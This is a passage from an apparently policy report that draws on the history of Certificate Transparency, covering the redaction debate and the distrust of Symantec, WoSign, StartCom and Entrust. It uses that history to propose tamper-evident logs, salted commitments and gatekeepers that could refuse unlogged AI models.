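Critics of redaction worried mainly that it would make monitoring unworkable. Suppose an outside firm runs a company's demonstration site, demo.example.com, and orders a redacted certificate for it. The certificate appears to the company's monitor only as ?.example.com. The monitor can't distinguish it from a forged certificate for www.example.com, so it has to raise an alarm. Sleevi (2016) argued in *Policy Discussion* that domain owners couldn't keep up if they had to investigate every such alarm.

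The owner could ask the CA for the hidden name, but the CA might refuse. The participants called this the problem of recourse. In *Recourse for domain owners who discover unknown certificates issued to their domain*, Sleevi (2016) didn't want a CA to be able to reject a revocation request by citing its own privacy policy. Hall later proposed that every CA publish a procedure for these inquiries and settle any dispute between the domain owner and the customer who had ordered the certificate.

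Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, a summary of the arguments on both sides, shows why it was hard to design a procedure for disclosing redacted names. Letting customers block disclosure could keep other people from using the procedure to uncover names that an honest company had good reason to hide, but it would also let an attacker who had obtained a forged certificate block disclosure.

Redaction would also have hidden some of the CAs' mistakes, such as host names with spaces in them, because nobody can spot a space in a hashed label.

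Another risk was that companies would redact everything by default, and Symantec's customers soon provided examples. In *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate*, Ayer describes how Chase and United Airlines chose to redact the names of websites that were already public. United replaced its certificates in time, but visitors to a Chase rewards site got a full-page warning in Chrome. Ayer also found that Amazon, FedEx and Goldman Sachs had redacted certificates for sites that were probably public. He partly blamed Symantec's instructions, which told customers only that browsers "may" display warnings.

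Google did consider compromises. One would have allowed ?.secret.example.com but not ?.example.com, so a company would have had to set aside part of its domain for private names. Modi objected that most of the Symantec customers who opted out of logging used names like secret.example.com and would have to rearrange their internal networks. Sleevi replied that this was the intention. Ayer suggested that domain owners could permit redaction through a DNS record, and their monitors could treat any other redaction as suspicious. Sleevi thought this was promising, but CAs didn't yet have to check such records, and outsiders couldn't have verified later that a CA had done so.

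In May 2016, Sleevi announced that Chrome would not accept redacted entries unless somebody resolved these concerns. He said Chrome was not rejecting redaction outright. Richard Salz, who supported redaction, replied that the outcome had seemed "pre-ordained" from the start.

It turned out to be final in practice. According to Ayer, Chrome's objections were partly why the IETF group moved redaction out of its draft for the next CT standard and into a separate document. Another difficulty was the extra work for browser makers. In the IETF discussion *Proposal to modularize pre certificate transformation*, one participant complained that the original mechanism forced browsers to take certificates apart and rebuild them.

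The separate draft expired in July 2017, according to its IETF page. When Hall tried to revive the idea in November of that year, Stradling said in *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction* that he would resume work if there was progress on Google's concerns and other people helped. No new version followed. RFC 9162, the standard the IETF eventually published, requires the precertificate to have the same contents as the final certificate, apart from the data that comes from the logs, so a CA cannot hide a label.

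Some security-conscious organisations did not want redaction. *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction* (Zacharopoulos, 2017) quotes in full a message from Eric Mill of the US General Services Administration, which was planning a new public CA with the Department of Defense. Mill said that neither agency was asking for redaction, and he called relying on secret host names "not only ineffective, but dangerous".

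DigiCert's customers can no longer opt out of logging. Google's Chrome documentation still recommends either wildcard certificates or settings that a company can change on its own devices.

### What an AI developer would want to hide

AI developers have stronger reasons for secrecy than most website owners. An attacker can use a host name only to find a target, whereas a transcript containing a model's explanation of how to make a virus more dangerous could do harm by itself. But the public can't check anything a developer hides.

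| What the developer would hide | Why | What the public could no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and transcripts from biology and hacking tests | They could teach somebody to do harm | Whether the test was hard enough and the scoring was fair |
| Details of safeguards and security measures | Attackers could use them to get round the safeguards or steal the weights | Whether the company has the protections its framework promises |
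| Tools, instructions and computing budget for a test | Rivals could copy them | Whether the testers made a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities |
| Name and purpose of an unreleased model | Rivals would learn about the product | Very little, if the entry has a code name and a hash of the weights |

California's SB 53 already allows this kind of secrecy. A developer can redact the documents it publishes under the act when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

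The EU code distinguishes more sharply between what officials and the public can see. Developers that sign it give the AI Office their full frameworks. If they have to publish anything, they can publish a summary without material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Officials who obtain the original document years later have to trust that nobody has edited it in the meantime. A log can let them check this without making the contents public.

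### Committing to a value without revealing it

The developer can publish a commitment, which is a hash that fixes a value without revealing it. Reilly proposes a separate commitment for each field of a record:

```
c = H(name || 0x00 || salt || 0x00 || value)
```

H is normally SHA-256, as in CT, and the zero bytes separate the parts. The salt is a random string of at least 128 bits, and every field gets a new one. The hash includes the field's name so that a company can't pass off one field's value as another's.

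Suppose Alder had hidden three fields in entry 5, its record of the hacking test, and a regulator later asked for the score. The hashes and the salt in this example are invented and shortened.

| Field | What the public sees | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Hacking | Hacking |
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Date | 16 March | 16 March |
| Tools | Commitment c3d8 | Commitment c3d8 |
| Computing budget | Commitment 19fa | Commitment 19fa |
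| Score | Commitment a04b | 42, with the salt 5e91 |

1. Before logging the run, Alder generates the salt 5e91 and computes SHA-256("score" || 0x00 || 5e91 || 0x00 || "42"), which gives a04b.
2. It publishes a04b in the log and keeps the score and the salt to itself.
3. When the regulator asks for the score, Alder sends 42 and the salt in a signed response that names the regulator as the recipient.
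4. The regulator repeats the calculation and gets a04b.
5. The regulator uses an inclusion proof to check that the record containing a04b is really in the log. Without this step, Alder could have made up a new record for the occasion.

If Alder had claimed a score of 30, it could not have found a salt that produced a04b. The regulator still can't tell what tools Alder used, because that field has its own salt. As with any log entry, the score itself could be false.

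An auditor would want Alder to commit to the transcripts of its tests, so that it couldn't edit them before she arrived. The draft would have to change to allow this, because Reilly doesn't let records include anything a model received or produced, even as a commitment, in order to protect personal data.

### Guessing a hidden value

A hash without a salt gives no protection to a field with only a few possible values. Suppose Alder logged whether Heron 1 had passed a test, and published the hash 2b7c. A journalist could simply try both answers:

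```
H("result" || 0x00 || "pass") = 83e1
H("result" || 0x00 || "fail") = 2b7c    <- matches the log
```

The journalist would need at most 101 guesses to find a score out of 100. If the hash included a secret 128-bit salt, the journalist would also have to guess the salt, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. The redaction draft hashed host names without a secret salt, so an attacker could have guessed common labels. One of the first guesses would have been "mail", which Scheitle and colleagues counted 14.4 million times in the logs.

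Using the same salt for every field would be nearly as bad. Once Alder opened one field to a regulator, the regulator could work out any other field with few possible values.

Losing the salt causes the opposite problem, because then nobody can prove what the field contained. Reilly uses this deliberately. A company that has to erase personal data destroys the value and the salt, and the log remains intact. A developer could do the same to an embarrassing score and call it an accident. The duty to keep unredacted originals should therefore cover the salts too. It would be safer still for the developer to deposit an encrypted copy with someone else on the day it makes the entry.

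### What the number and timing of entries reveal

Hiding every field wouldn't hide the existence of the entries. The device makers had this problem with certificates because, as Mozilla pointed out, redacted certificates can still be counted. Reilly gives the example of several suspension records in quick succession, from which readers would know that something had gone wrong before the company reported it. In Alder's log, a rival who saw a new model version on 8 March, followed by two test plans due on 22 March, would suspect that a launch was coming, even if Alder had hidden the model's name.

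Reilly suggests publishing entries in batches on a fixed schedule and filling in unused optional fields so that records look alike. But batching can destroy useful evidence. If Alder published all its March entries on 1 April, readers couldn't tell whether it had registered the hacking test before or after running it.

Alder could avoid this by logging a single salted hash every evening, covering that day's entries or an empty list, and publishing the entries at the end of the month. Rivals would learn nothing from the daily hashes, and readers could later confirm which day Alder recorded each entry. Developers would have to report incidents sooner than that, and accept that a prompt report reveals that an incident happened.

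### Who should see what, and when

The three checks on Alder's log need dates, hashes of weights, the names of tests and references between entries. If Alder replaced the hash of the weights with a salted commitment in both its approval and deployment entries, the two commitments would differ even for identical weights, because each would have its own salt. The program could then no longer detect that Alder had released a different version from the one it approved.

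A log could therefore have a minimum set of fields that no developer may hide. These might be the type of record, the developer, the hash of the weights, the framework version, the name of the test, the dates, the references to other entries and the role responsible. The set should probably also include whether the result crossed the threshold. None of these fields would teach anyone to make a weapon. Developers already publish this kind of conclusion in system cards, although thieves might take an interest in a model that crossed a threshold.

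Delayed opening suits information that only needs to stay secret for a limited time. Alder could hide a new model's name until launch and the tools used in a test for a year, and state both deadlines publicly in the record. At each deadline, it would publish the hidden value and its salt so that anyone could check them. A program could list every overdue field. Website owners could similarly replace wildcard certificates with ordinary ones after announcing a product. But a year is too long to hide information that would have been a reason to stop a release, and instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous would still be unsafe to publish after a year.

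For material like that, the log would need tiered access, with fields that auditors and regulators can open but the public can't. Only this one of the three arrangements lets somebody examine a dangerous detail before the release. The public has to take that person's word for what the field contains, although an auditor could log a signed statement that she had opened it and that it supported the developer's conclusion. The dispute over recourse suggests settling in advance who can demand that a field be opened. A developer that could refuse would be like the holder of a forged certificate who could veto its disclosure.

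Developers would worry about leaks, and Reilly notes that officials may ask for everything because requesting an extra field takes them almost no effort. Under the draft, each signed response names its recipient so a company can trace a leaked copy. That works only if the leaker passes on the whole response. The value and the salt alone would be enough to convince a newspaper that the information was genuine, since they would match the commitment in the public log. Alder should therefore open a field only to people it would trust with the plain document.

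These arrangements can be combined, with the minimum set always public, most other fields published after a set delay, and only the dangerous ones restricted indefinitely. Some developers will still hide too much, as Chase did with a website that anyone could visit. The log could require a public reason for each hidden field, chosen from a short list based on the grounds in SB 53, and software could count how often each developer gave each reason. If Alder called its computing budget a trade secret in nine runs out of ten and its competitors hardly ever did, readers would at least know to question that claim.

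## How browsers sanctioned Symantec, WoSign and StartCom

Logs and monitors can expose a CA that breaks the rules, but only the companies whose software trusts that CA can punish it. Each browser or operating-system vendor has a root programme, a set of rules for which CAs it trusts. A vendor's heaviest penalty is distrust, which means it stops accepting some or all of a CA's certificates. In 2016 browsers imposed this penalty on two linked CAs, WoSign in China and StartCom in Israel. A year later they announced that they would remove Symantec, one of the world's largest CAs, which had first been caught breaking the rules in 2015.

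### Symantec's test certificates

The unauthorised google.com certificate that Google discovered in September 2015 was an EV precertificate from Thawte, a CA owned by Symantec. SecurityWeek reported that it had appeared in the CT logs. Symantec's staff had created it to test their own systems. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public list of the company's failures, they had been making similar test certificates since 2009, some for domains owned by Google, Opera Software and others.

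Google's search of the logs showed that Symantec's first count of 23 certificates was too low, so Symantec searched again. On 12 October it announced another 164, which gives the total of 187 found in many accounts. In the discussion under Kathleen Wilson (2015), *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*, Stradling of Comodo counted 187 rows in the list that was supposed to contain the 164. Three certificates appeared twice, so the list apparently combined both batches and contained 184 different certificates. Symantec later said at least five of those were legitimate, including one that a customer had authorised and installed on its own website.

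Symantec had also issued test certificates for domains that nobody had registered. It put the number at 3,073 and lowered it to 2,548 a day later. Sleevi gives 2,458, so one of the last two figures probably has two digits swapped. These certificates were less dangerous because there was no real website to impersonate. Mozilla individually blocked the 164 certificates for registered domains but not these.

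The logs prompted the investigation, but when Stradling looked up every serial number on Symantec's list, he found only a handful in crt.sh. Most of the certificates on the list weren't EV certificates, so Symantec had no reason to log them. The rest of the count came from Symantec's own records, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was complete. Stradling could partly check it against Comodo's old records of certificates that websites had presented to visitors. These showed two of the supposed test certificates in use on public sites, although Symantec had said that its test certificates never left its control. Symantec replied that both were ordinary certificates, which meant that its list was wrong.

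Symantec fired three employees. Browsers continued to trust the company, but Google ordered it to log all new certificates from June 2016, because logging more than extended-validation (EV) certificates might have exposed the problem sooner. Google also asked Symantec why it had missed the certificates that Google found, and asked for an outside audit of whether employees could have obtained the private keys and whether anybody could tamper with Symantec's internal records. Wilson, who ran Mozilla's root programme, made much the same demands and tracked them in a public ticket.

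### WoSign and the SHA-1 deadline

WoSign's most serious offence involved SHA-1, an older hash function that had become too weak for signing certificates. The industry's rules banned CAs from using it for new certificates from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking the start date in each certificate, but the CA chooses that date. A CA could sign a certificate in January 2016, date it December 2015, and browsers would accept it. Such a certificate would have been useful to some customers, such as payment companies whose old card terminals couldn't handle the newer SHA-256.

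In July 2016, a security researcher tried StartCom's new automatic issuing service. He changed one value in his request and received two certificates from WoSign instead of StartCom, signed with SHA-1 and dated 20 December 2015. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, the report of the investigation that followed, identifies 62 suspicious WoSign certificates with that date, including these two.

That day was a Sunday. WoSign's staff normally issued this kind of certificate by hand on working days, so regularly that their lunch break was visible in the data. The 62 certificates had start times spread over all 24 hours. Mozilla thought it unlikely that the staff had worked all day and night, but WoSign could still deny backdating the certificates.

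### What an independent timestamp proves

Six of the 62 were EV certificates with embedded SCTs, which carry a timestamp set by the log. The table uses the dates in Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, converted to Chinese time.

| Website | Start date written by WoSign | Date of the SCT |
|---|---|---|
| yffsc.com | 20 December 2015 | 4 January 2016 |
| congfubao.com | 20 December 2015 | 5 January 2016 |
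| my.xbniao.com | 20 December 2015 | 18 January 2016 |
| passport.huayingjuhe.com | 20 December 2015 | 31 December 2015 |
| puxbao.com | 20 December 2015 | 31 December 2015 |
| modai.cc | 20 December 2015 | 31 December 2015 |

A CA has to embed the SCT before it signs the final certificate, so WoSign can't have signed the certificate for my.xbniao.com before 18 January, whatever start date it wrote. It couldn't have changed the date in the SCT either, because that would have invalidated the log's signature. To get an SCT dated 20 December, it would have needed help from a dishonest log operator.

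Only the first three certificates prove that WoSign broke the ban. WoSign signed the last three at least 11 days after the start date, but it could have done so on 31 December, just before the deadline.

WoSign blamed a delay between application and issuance, combined with a software bug. But among the 898 EV certificates it had issued with embedded SCTs, the gap between the two dates had never exceeded 51 hours except in these six. Even an innocent delay wouldn't have excused them, because the rule banned signing with SHA-1 in January, even for an application from December.

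Late logging alone is much weaker evidence of backdating, because anyone can log a certificate months after the CA signed it. Mozilla faced this problem with Tyro, an Australian payment company. Tyro's SHA-1 certificate from another CA expired on 7 June 2016. The next day a replacement from StartCom appeared in a log, also signed with SHA-1 and dated 20 December 2015. Tyro could in theory have bought it six months early and not used it until then. But StartCom's website had been closed for an upgrade on 20 December, Tyro had never used StartCom before, and the certificate combined old and new StartCom formats in a way Mozilla had seen in only one other certificate, also for Tyro. Mozilla concluded that StartCom had backdated both.

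In WoSign's October report, which Markham (2016) summarised for Mozilla's mailing list in *WoSign*, the company eventually admitted to issuing 64 backdated certificates, some on purpose and others by mistake through the same system. It also said that its chief executive, Richard Wang, had approved the ones for Tyro.

### The concealed purchase of StartCom

Wang could approve a StartCom certificate because WoSign had secretly bought StartCom. Mozilla's rules require a CA to disclose a change of ownership. WoSign had taken full control on 1 November 2015 through companies in Britain and Hong Kong, and a Hebrew-speaking lawyer confirmed this for Mozilla from the Israeli documents. Markham put the findings to the two companies, but neither commented on the purchase within his 48-hour deadline. WoSign later called it "an equity investment" and insisted that it and StartCom were run separately.

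Certificates in the public archives suggested otherwise. The first digit of WoSign's serial numbers was always from 1 to 6, although hexadecimal digits run from 0 to f. StartCom's serial numbers began to follow the same pattern after its website reopened in December 2015. StartCom had also issued fewer certificates on Fridays and Saturdays, the Israeli weekend, but after the reopening its quiet days were Saturday and Sunday. Mozilla asked WoSign for the code that generated its serial numbers, ran it, and found that it didn't produce this first-digit pattern.

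This evidence required a large public collection of certificates, but not a Merkle tree. Neither company had disguised the weekend pattern in its certificate dates.

### What Mozilla did about it

Besides backdating, Mozilla's case included a fault in WoSign's system that in 2015 had let applicants add domains they didn't control after passing the check for one they did. An applicant who controlled one page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, obtained a certificate for the whole of github.com. WoSign noticed the GitHub certificates the next day and revoked them, but it didn't look for others. It fixed the fault two months later in an unrelated update. Almost a year after the original report, the applicant told Google that a certificate issued the same way for a university was still valid.

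WoSign offered to issue certificates only for the Chinese market. Mozilla refused, saying that its users in China needed trustworthy CAs as much as anyone else. It proposed to reject new certificates from WoSign and StartCom for at least a year. To return, they would need a readiness audit, a code review by auditors Mozilla chose, and SCTs from independent logs in every certificate. Mozilla also said it would stop accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of WoSign's problems.

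WoSign's parent company, Qihoo 360, removed Wang, promised to separate the two CAs, and asked Mozilla to judge StartCom separately. Markham was willing to consider this. Ayer objected that a badly run CA shouldn't be able to save part of its business by moving it to another company after being caught. Two days later, Qihoo's security chief disclosed that StartCom and WoSign had been sharing signing servers. Mozilla distrusted new certificates from both and announced the decision in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates*.

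To enforce the ban, Firefox judged whether a certificate was new by its start date, the field that WoSign had falsified. Mozilla acknowledged this weakness and warned that if anyone discovered more backdating, by any means, it would immediately and permanently remove all of both companies' roots. Apple used the public logs instead. It continued to accept existing certificates from a WoSign issuing unit only if they had been logged by 19 September 2016, so a false start date would not have made Apple accept a newer certificate.

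### Symantec's partners

Symantec had been logging its new certificates for seven months when Ayer reported a batch of suspicious ones in January 2017. Boing Boing (2017) gives the number as 108. Symantec traced them to CrossCert, a South Korean company it allowed to issue certificates in its name, and the confirmed total rose to 127. Some certificates named domains that neither company owned, and others had "test" where the customer's details should have been.

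Browser staff couldn't tell from the logs how this had happened, because the certificates didn't show which partner had issued them. They had to question Symantec and read its partners' audit reports. CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and Symantec had no routine for reviewing the overrides. CrossCert had also narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, which Symantec failed to notice. Another partner, Certsuperior, had poorly trained staff and an insecure network, and people without clearance could issue certificates. Symantec had received an audit report that recorded all of these problems.

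Sleevi (2017), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, wrote that the affair had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000. The larger number roughly matches the total that Symantec's four partners had issued, with more than 10,000 from CrossCert and more than 20,000 from the others. Nobody could vouch for the checks behind these certificates, though nobody showed that 30,000 were false. Symantec proposed to sort the good certificates from the bad partly by using the partners' own records.

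Mozilla gave Symantec credit for closing the partner programme quickly, but Symantec considered revoking all the certificates disproportionate. By then Google had lost confidence in Symantec. Google's first plan, in March 2017, would have cut the maximum lifetime of the Symantec certificates it accepted from 33 months to nine over six versions of Chrome, and removed their EV status for at least a year. Website owners complained that they couldn't work out when their sites would stop working.

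After months of argument, Google, Mozilla and Symantec settled on a simpler plan. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes how Symantec would move to new systems run by an independent partner while it rebuilt its own. DigiCert became that partner in December 2017. Chrome 66, due in April 2018, would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when Google's logging order took effect. Mozilla planned to do the same in May and to remove Symantec's old roots in October. Meanwhile, Symantec had decided to leave the certificate business and sold it to DigiCert for about $950 million and a 30% stake in DigiCert.

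### Distrust by log date

Chrome now has a cleaner way to remove a CA. Practically every public certificate now carries SCTs, so Chrome can use their dates to tell old certificates from new ones. Google first announced this method in June 2024, for Entrust, the CA whose representative had campaigned for redaction. The rule amounts to this:

```
if the certificate leads back to an Entrust root
   and its earliest SCT is dated after 11 November 2024:
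       reject it
```

A bank with an Entrust certificate from October 2024 could keep using it until it was due for renewal, a grace period that DigiNotar's customers didn't get. The bank then had to buy from another CA, but visitors to its site need not have noticed the change. Under the 398-day limit, the last of the old Entrust certificates expired by mid-December 2025.

Entrust could still write any start date on a certificate, but an honest log wouldn't issue a backdated SCT for it. Because the rule uses the earliest SCT, one dishonest log would be enough to evade it. That log would then have to either add the backdated entry to its tree, where monitors would see it, or leave the certificate out and risk discovery through SCT auditing.

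This is the wrong method after a break-in, because certificates forged before the deadline would keep working. A vendor can block those individually if it knows about them, as Mozilla did with the 62 WoSign certificates and the two for Tyro. DigiNotar's investigators couldn't establish how many forged certificates there were, so browsers had to reject all of the company's certificates.

### Entrust and the 2025 removals

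Google cited six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and too little progress, as documented in Entrust's public incident reports. That spring, for example, Entrust had issued thousands of EV certificates without a required link to its policy document and had been slow to revoke them. Google didn't accuse Entrust of forging certificates or lying about dates. Mozilla reached a similar decision a month after Google. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in early 2025.

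In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would also reject new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, and NETLOCK, the Hungarian CA whose faulty certificates somebody had found with a linter a year earlier. The change applied to certificates with SCTs dated after 31 July. The reasons were much the same as for Entrust, a pattern of failures and unkept commitments.

No single log entry could have justified these decisions. A missing link harms nobody, and most CAs have made similar mistakes. But a CA that can't fix a small fault after promising to will probably handle a serious one badly too, as WoSign did with GitHub.

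If browsers remove a CA because of what it wrote in its own incident reports, they risk punishing honesty, and other CAs may report less. Two things limit the damage. Many technical faults are visible in the logs, so a CA that keeps quiet about them risks having someone else report them. Google also objected mainly to what Entrust did after reporting its mistakes, and a CA can report many incidents and still keep its promises about them.

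### Did large CAs get gentler treatment?

Symantec clearly got more time because of its size, as Google acknowledged in its March 2017 proposal. Symantec had accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates in January 2015, and for 42% of the certificate checks that Firefox reported, though that figure gives more weight to busy sites. Google thought that removing such a large company immediately would break too many sites and teach users to ignore warnings. Mozilla planned to remove the old roots in October 2018, 21 months after Ayer's January 2017 report. WoSign lost trust for new certificates about three months after the researcher's discovery.

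The comparison is somewhat unfair to the browsers, because both the penalties and the conduct differed. WoSign's existing customers could keep their certificates at first, while Symantec's had to replace theirs even if they were still valid. In the mailing-list debate of October 2016, before the CrossCert affair, Markham argued that WoSign was worse because it had given certificates to the wrong people and had provably lied. Sleevi, who worked for Google but also advised Mozilla's root programme, objected that in most cases nobody can prove a CA is lying, so this standard rewards CAs whose lies are harder to detect.

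Sleevi had a point, but Symantec's mild treatment in 2015 is by itself only weak evidence of favouritism, because WoSign had also got off lightly the first time. In April 2015 Google privately told WoSign about a series of rule violations, the company corrected them, and nothing further happened. Mozilla didn't hear about the violations until the following year.

Later cases fit the same pattern, with larger CAs getting more notice. Entrust had about four and a half months between Google's announcement and the cut-off, and the two smaller CAs removed in 2025 had two months. Symantec was too big to remove at once, but it was still out of the business within a year of the CrossCert discovery.

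### Why CAs took the threat seriously

Browser vendors' decisions held up partly because they judged CAs by written rules, even when that helped the accused. Mozilla found that WoSign had issued 1,132 SHA-1 certificates with overly long lifetimes in early 2015, but didn't count this as a violation because the rule said "should not" instead of "must not". It also cleared WoSign of blame for a certificate for alicdn.com after the domain's owner confirmed that an attacker had briefly controlled the site. It dropped two accusations against Symantec because the evidence was too weak. Dropping these accusations made the remaining ones hard to dismiss as a vendetta.

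Publishing the evidence let people outside the browser companies check it and add to it. A researcher at the security firm Computest did much of the work on WoSign's dates, and Stradling built the search site that everybody used. The CAs' public replies were also useful, sometimes in ways that hurt the CAs. WoSign's first incident report included a screenshot from one of its servers, and another researcher noticed that it showed software almost five years out of date. Private audits had missed this and many other problems.

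The sanctions depended on customers being able to switch to another CA. A website owner who lost a Symantec certificate could buy one from a competitor, often within minutes, and visitors saw no difference. Switching was harder for some customers. Some companies needed a CA that very old devices recognised, and in the discussion under Sleevi's proposal a former StartCom customer complained that other CAs charged more than ten times as much. Google set a long timetable largely to help such customers.

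Vendors also had to avoid acting alone because, as Google noted, users tend to blame the browser if only one rejects a CA. When Google settled its final dates in July 2017, Markham asked whether Mozilla should move faster. Moving faster would have made Firefox the first browser to break the affected sites, so Mozilla's default was to accept Google's dates.

Vendors could also impose penalties short of removal. They could require a CA to log all its certificates, take away its EV status, shorten the life of its certificates, or reject only new ones. They imposed the logging requirement on Symantec in 2015, and the certificates it had to log helped bring about its removal two years later.

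## Who could refuse unlogged models and sanction their developers

Browser vendors could remove Symantec as a trusted certificate authority because they controlled which certificates their browsers accepted. No company or agency has that much control over AI models, but several have some.

### What makes a browser a good gatekeeper

Visitors reach a website through a browser, which automatically checks every certificate for evidence of logging. Refusing a certificate usually does the browser vendor little harm, because the website can get another from a different CA. Vendors also compete for users rather than for the favour of CAs.

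Google has a potential conflict of interest because it makes Chrome, operates logs and runs a CA, Google Trust Services. In theory, it could overlook its own CA's mistakes or punish a rival's. But Apple and Mozilla decide independently whether to trust Google's CA, and its certificates need SCTs from two separate log operators, like any other CA's. Google also has little financial reason to cheat, since it earns far more from people using the web than from certificates.

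Chrome can't enforce logging for AI models as it does for certificates, because when someone opens a chatbot's website, the browser receives the site's certificate but nothing that identifies the model writing the answers.

### Who could take the browser's place

The table compares the main candidates on the same four points.

| Candidate | Stands between model and user? | Can check automatically? | Cost of refusing a model | Answers to |
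|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | For customers who buy through it | Yes, if it can read the weights | Lost sales, and sometimes a loss on its own investment | Customers and shareholders |
| App store | For phone apps only | Only with the developer's help | Moderate | Phone owners and shareholders |
| Chip or compute provider | No, but it is involved before training | Partly | Loss of a very large customer | Mainly the developers |
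| Government buyer | For its own staff | When it buys or updates | Low if a rival's model is as good | The public |
| Enterprise customer | For its own products | With attestation | Cost of switching | Its own customers |
| Insurer | No | No | One lost premium | Shareholders |
| Regulator | No, but it may be able to order others to refuse | No | Political pressure | The public |

Cloud platforms come closest to the browser's position. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to other companies' models through their clouds, and a cloud that can read a model's weights can hash them, which an ordinary customer can't do. It could run a check like this one:

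```
when a developer uploads model M:
    h = SHA-256(weights of M)
    D = the deployment record for h
    A = the approval that D relies on
    if D or A is missing, or an inclusion proof fails,
       or A.weights != h:
           refuse to run M
```

A cloud that followed this rule would have refused Heron 1, because Alder approved weights 7c1e but released d09b. Hashing a very large file takes a while, so the cloud would hash the weights once, when the model arrived, not for every request.

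However, a developer can also sell access through its own website. If it rents computers from a cloud company, that company could make the check a condition of the rental contract. But if the developer encrypts its files, the cloud company would know that its chips were busy but not which weights they were running.

The cloud companies also have conflicts of interest, which seem more serious than Google's conflict over certificates. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic, and all three build their own models. Microsoft would lose sales and damage its own investment if it refused an OpenAI model, and a competitor whose model it refused would suspect its motives.

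*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of what can go wrong when governments leave oversight to companies with a stake in the result. Reliance on private credit ratings contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis, and investigators of Boeing's recent crashes blamed failings in a system that let the company certify parts of its own work.

A fixed check of whether a log contains a particular hash reduces this problem, because anyone can repeat it and the result isn't a matter of opinion. But cloud providers shouldn't decide questions of judgement, such as whether a developer's conduct is bad enough to justify refusing all its new models.

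App stores have less control. Apple and Google could require every app to identify the logged model it uses, but the model normally runs on the developer's servers, where the store can't inspect it. A developer removed from the store could send people to its website instead. Google also has its own model to promote.

Companies that supply chips and computing power could affect even models that never reach a customer, because developers need those supplies before training starts. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required operators of computing clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

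A similar rule could make a provider check for recent log entries before renewing a contract. But a chip maker can't easily take back chips it has sold, and many large developers have their own data centres. These developers are also some of the industry's biggest customers, so a supplier would be reluctant to refuse them without a legal order.

A government buyer can require logging in its contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar requirement for audits, with especially strict rules in areas such as health and defence. If three developers offer comparable models and one has gaps in its log, a health ministry loses little by choosing one of the other two. But a defence ministry that badly wants the most capable model may be tempted to waive the rule.

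Government contracts could also give insurers more influence. Brundage and colleagues want these contracts to require developers to carry explicit cover for AI-related risks. A developer would then need an insurer's approval, and the insurer could demand complete log entries before offering a policy. This would affect what careless developers pay, but an insurer that reviews a policy once a year can't stop an unlogged model on the day of its release.

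An enterprise customer can refuse unlogged models immediately, but may not want to do so alone. A bank that insists on a logged model has to pay to switch, while its competitors keep using the unlogged one. A rule that applied to all of them would remove this disadvantage.

### Allowing customers to use only registered models

McKernon and colleagues propose such a rule. They want governments to keep registries of the most capable models, and would enforce registration mainly by making it illegal for other companies to use a model that should be registered but isn't. It would work like this:

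1. A developer registers a model before release and receives a unique identifier for it.
2. The registry puts the model on a public, searchable list and issues a digital certificate and a logo that the developer can display.
3. A business checks that the model is registered before using it or selling access to it.
4. If the business uses an unregistered model anyway, it faces a fine that depends on the scale of use and, for a large organisation, on its annual turnover.

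They cite existing duties of this kind. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, pharmacies have to check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug, and American employers face penalties for knowingly hiring people who aren't allowed to work. Companies would get six to 12 months to prepare. The government would concentrate on businesses such as makers of phones, search engines and software, rather than on prosecuting ordinary people who chat with an unregistered model.

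This is the closest legal equivalent to a browser's refusal, because the developer loses sales without an inspector having to visit. McKernon and colleagues compare the proposed certificate to the ones that produce a padlock icon in a browser. They also propose fining developers, by the day or as a share of turnover, but consider the loss of customers the more important incentive.

A browser checks a signature each time it connects, but a busy purchasing department might check a registry once or just look for the logo. Anyone can copy a logo from another company's website, and the proposal acknowledges that counterfeiting would have to be prevented.

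Customers also might not know whether the rule applied to a model, because the proposal exempts models below certain thresholds, such as one for computing power used in training, and a developer may keep the amount it used secret. McKernon and colleagues expect large customers to demand a contractual guarantee that a model is either registered or exempt. It would be better for the developer to log a signed claim of exemption, because everyone could see it and a regulator could investigate it.

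Registration would also prove less than a good set of log entries. The proposal excludes licensing and mandatory safety standards on the grounds that methods for testing AI are still immature. A customer could therefore confirm that a developer had registered a model, but not that the developer had finished the tests its own framework requires.

A log could make the rule stricter and easier to follow. The law could forbid cloud platforms to run a covered model without a deployment record for its exact weights, and the platforms could check automatically for thousands of customers. Because every platform would have to refuse the same model, none would lose business to a less careful rival. A platform would have to refuse even if it had invested in the developer.

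### The legal powers in late 2026

No American state yet has a rule against unlogged models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models, which they define as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU has wider powers under its AI Act, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies.

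| Law or agreement | Largest penalty | Could it compel logging? | How could it use a log as evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not directly | To check documents a developer supplies |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Only if the developer's framework promises it | To show a broken promise or a false statement |
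| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | As in California, and perhaps through a required filing | As in California, and in yearly audits |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | Perhaps through new rules | To check what a developer publishes and reports |
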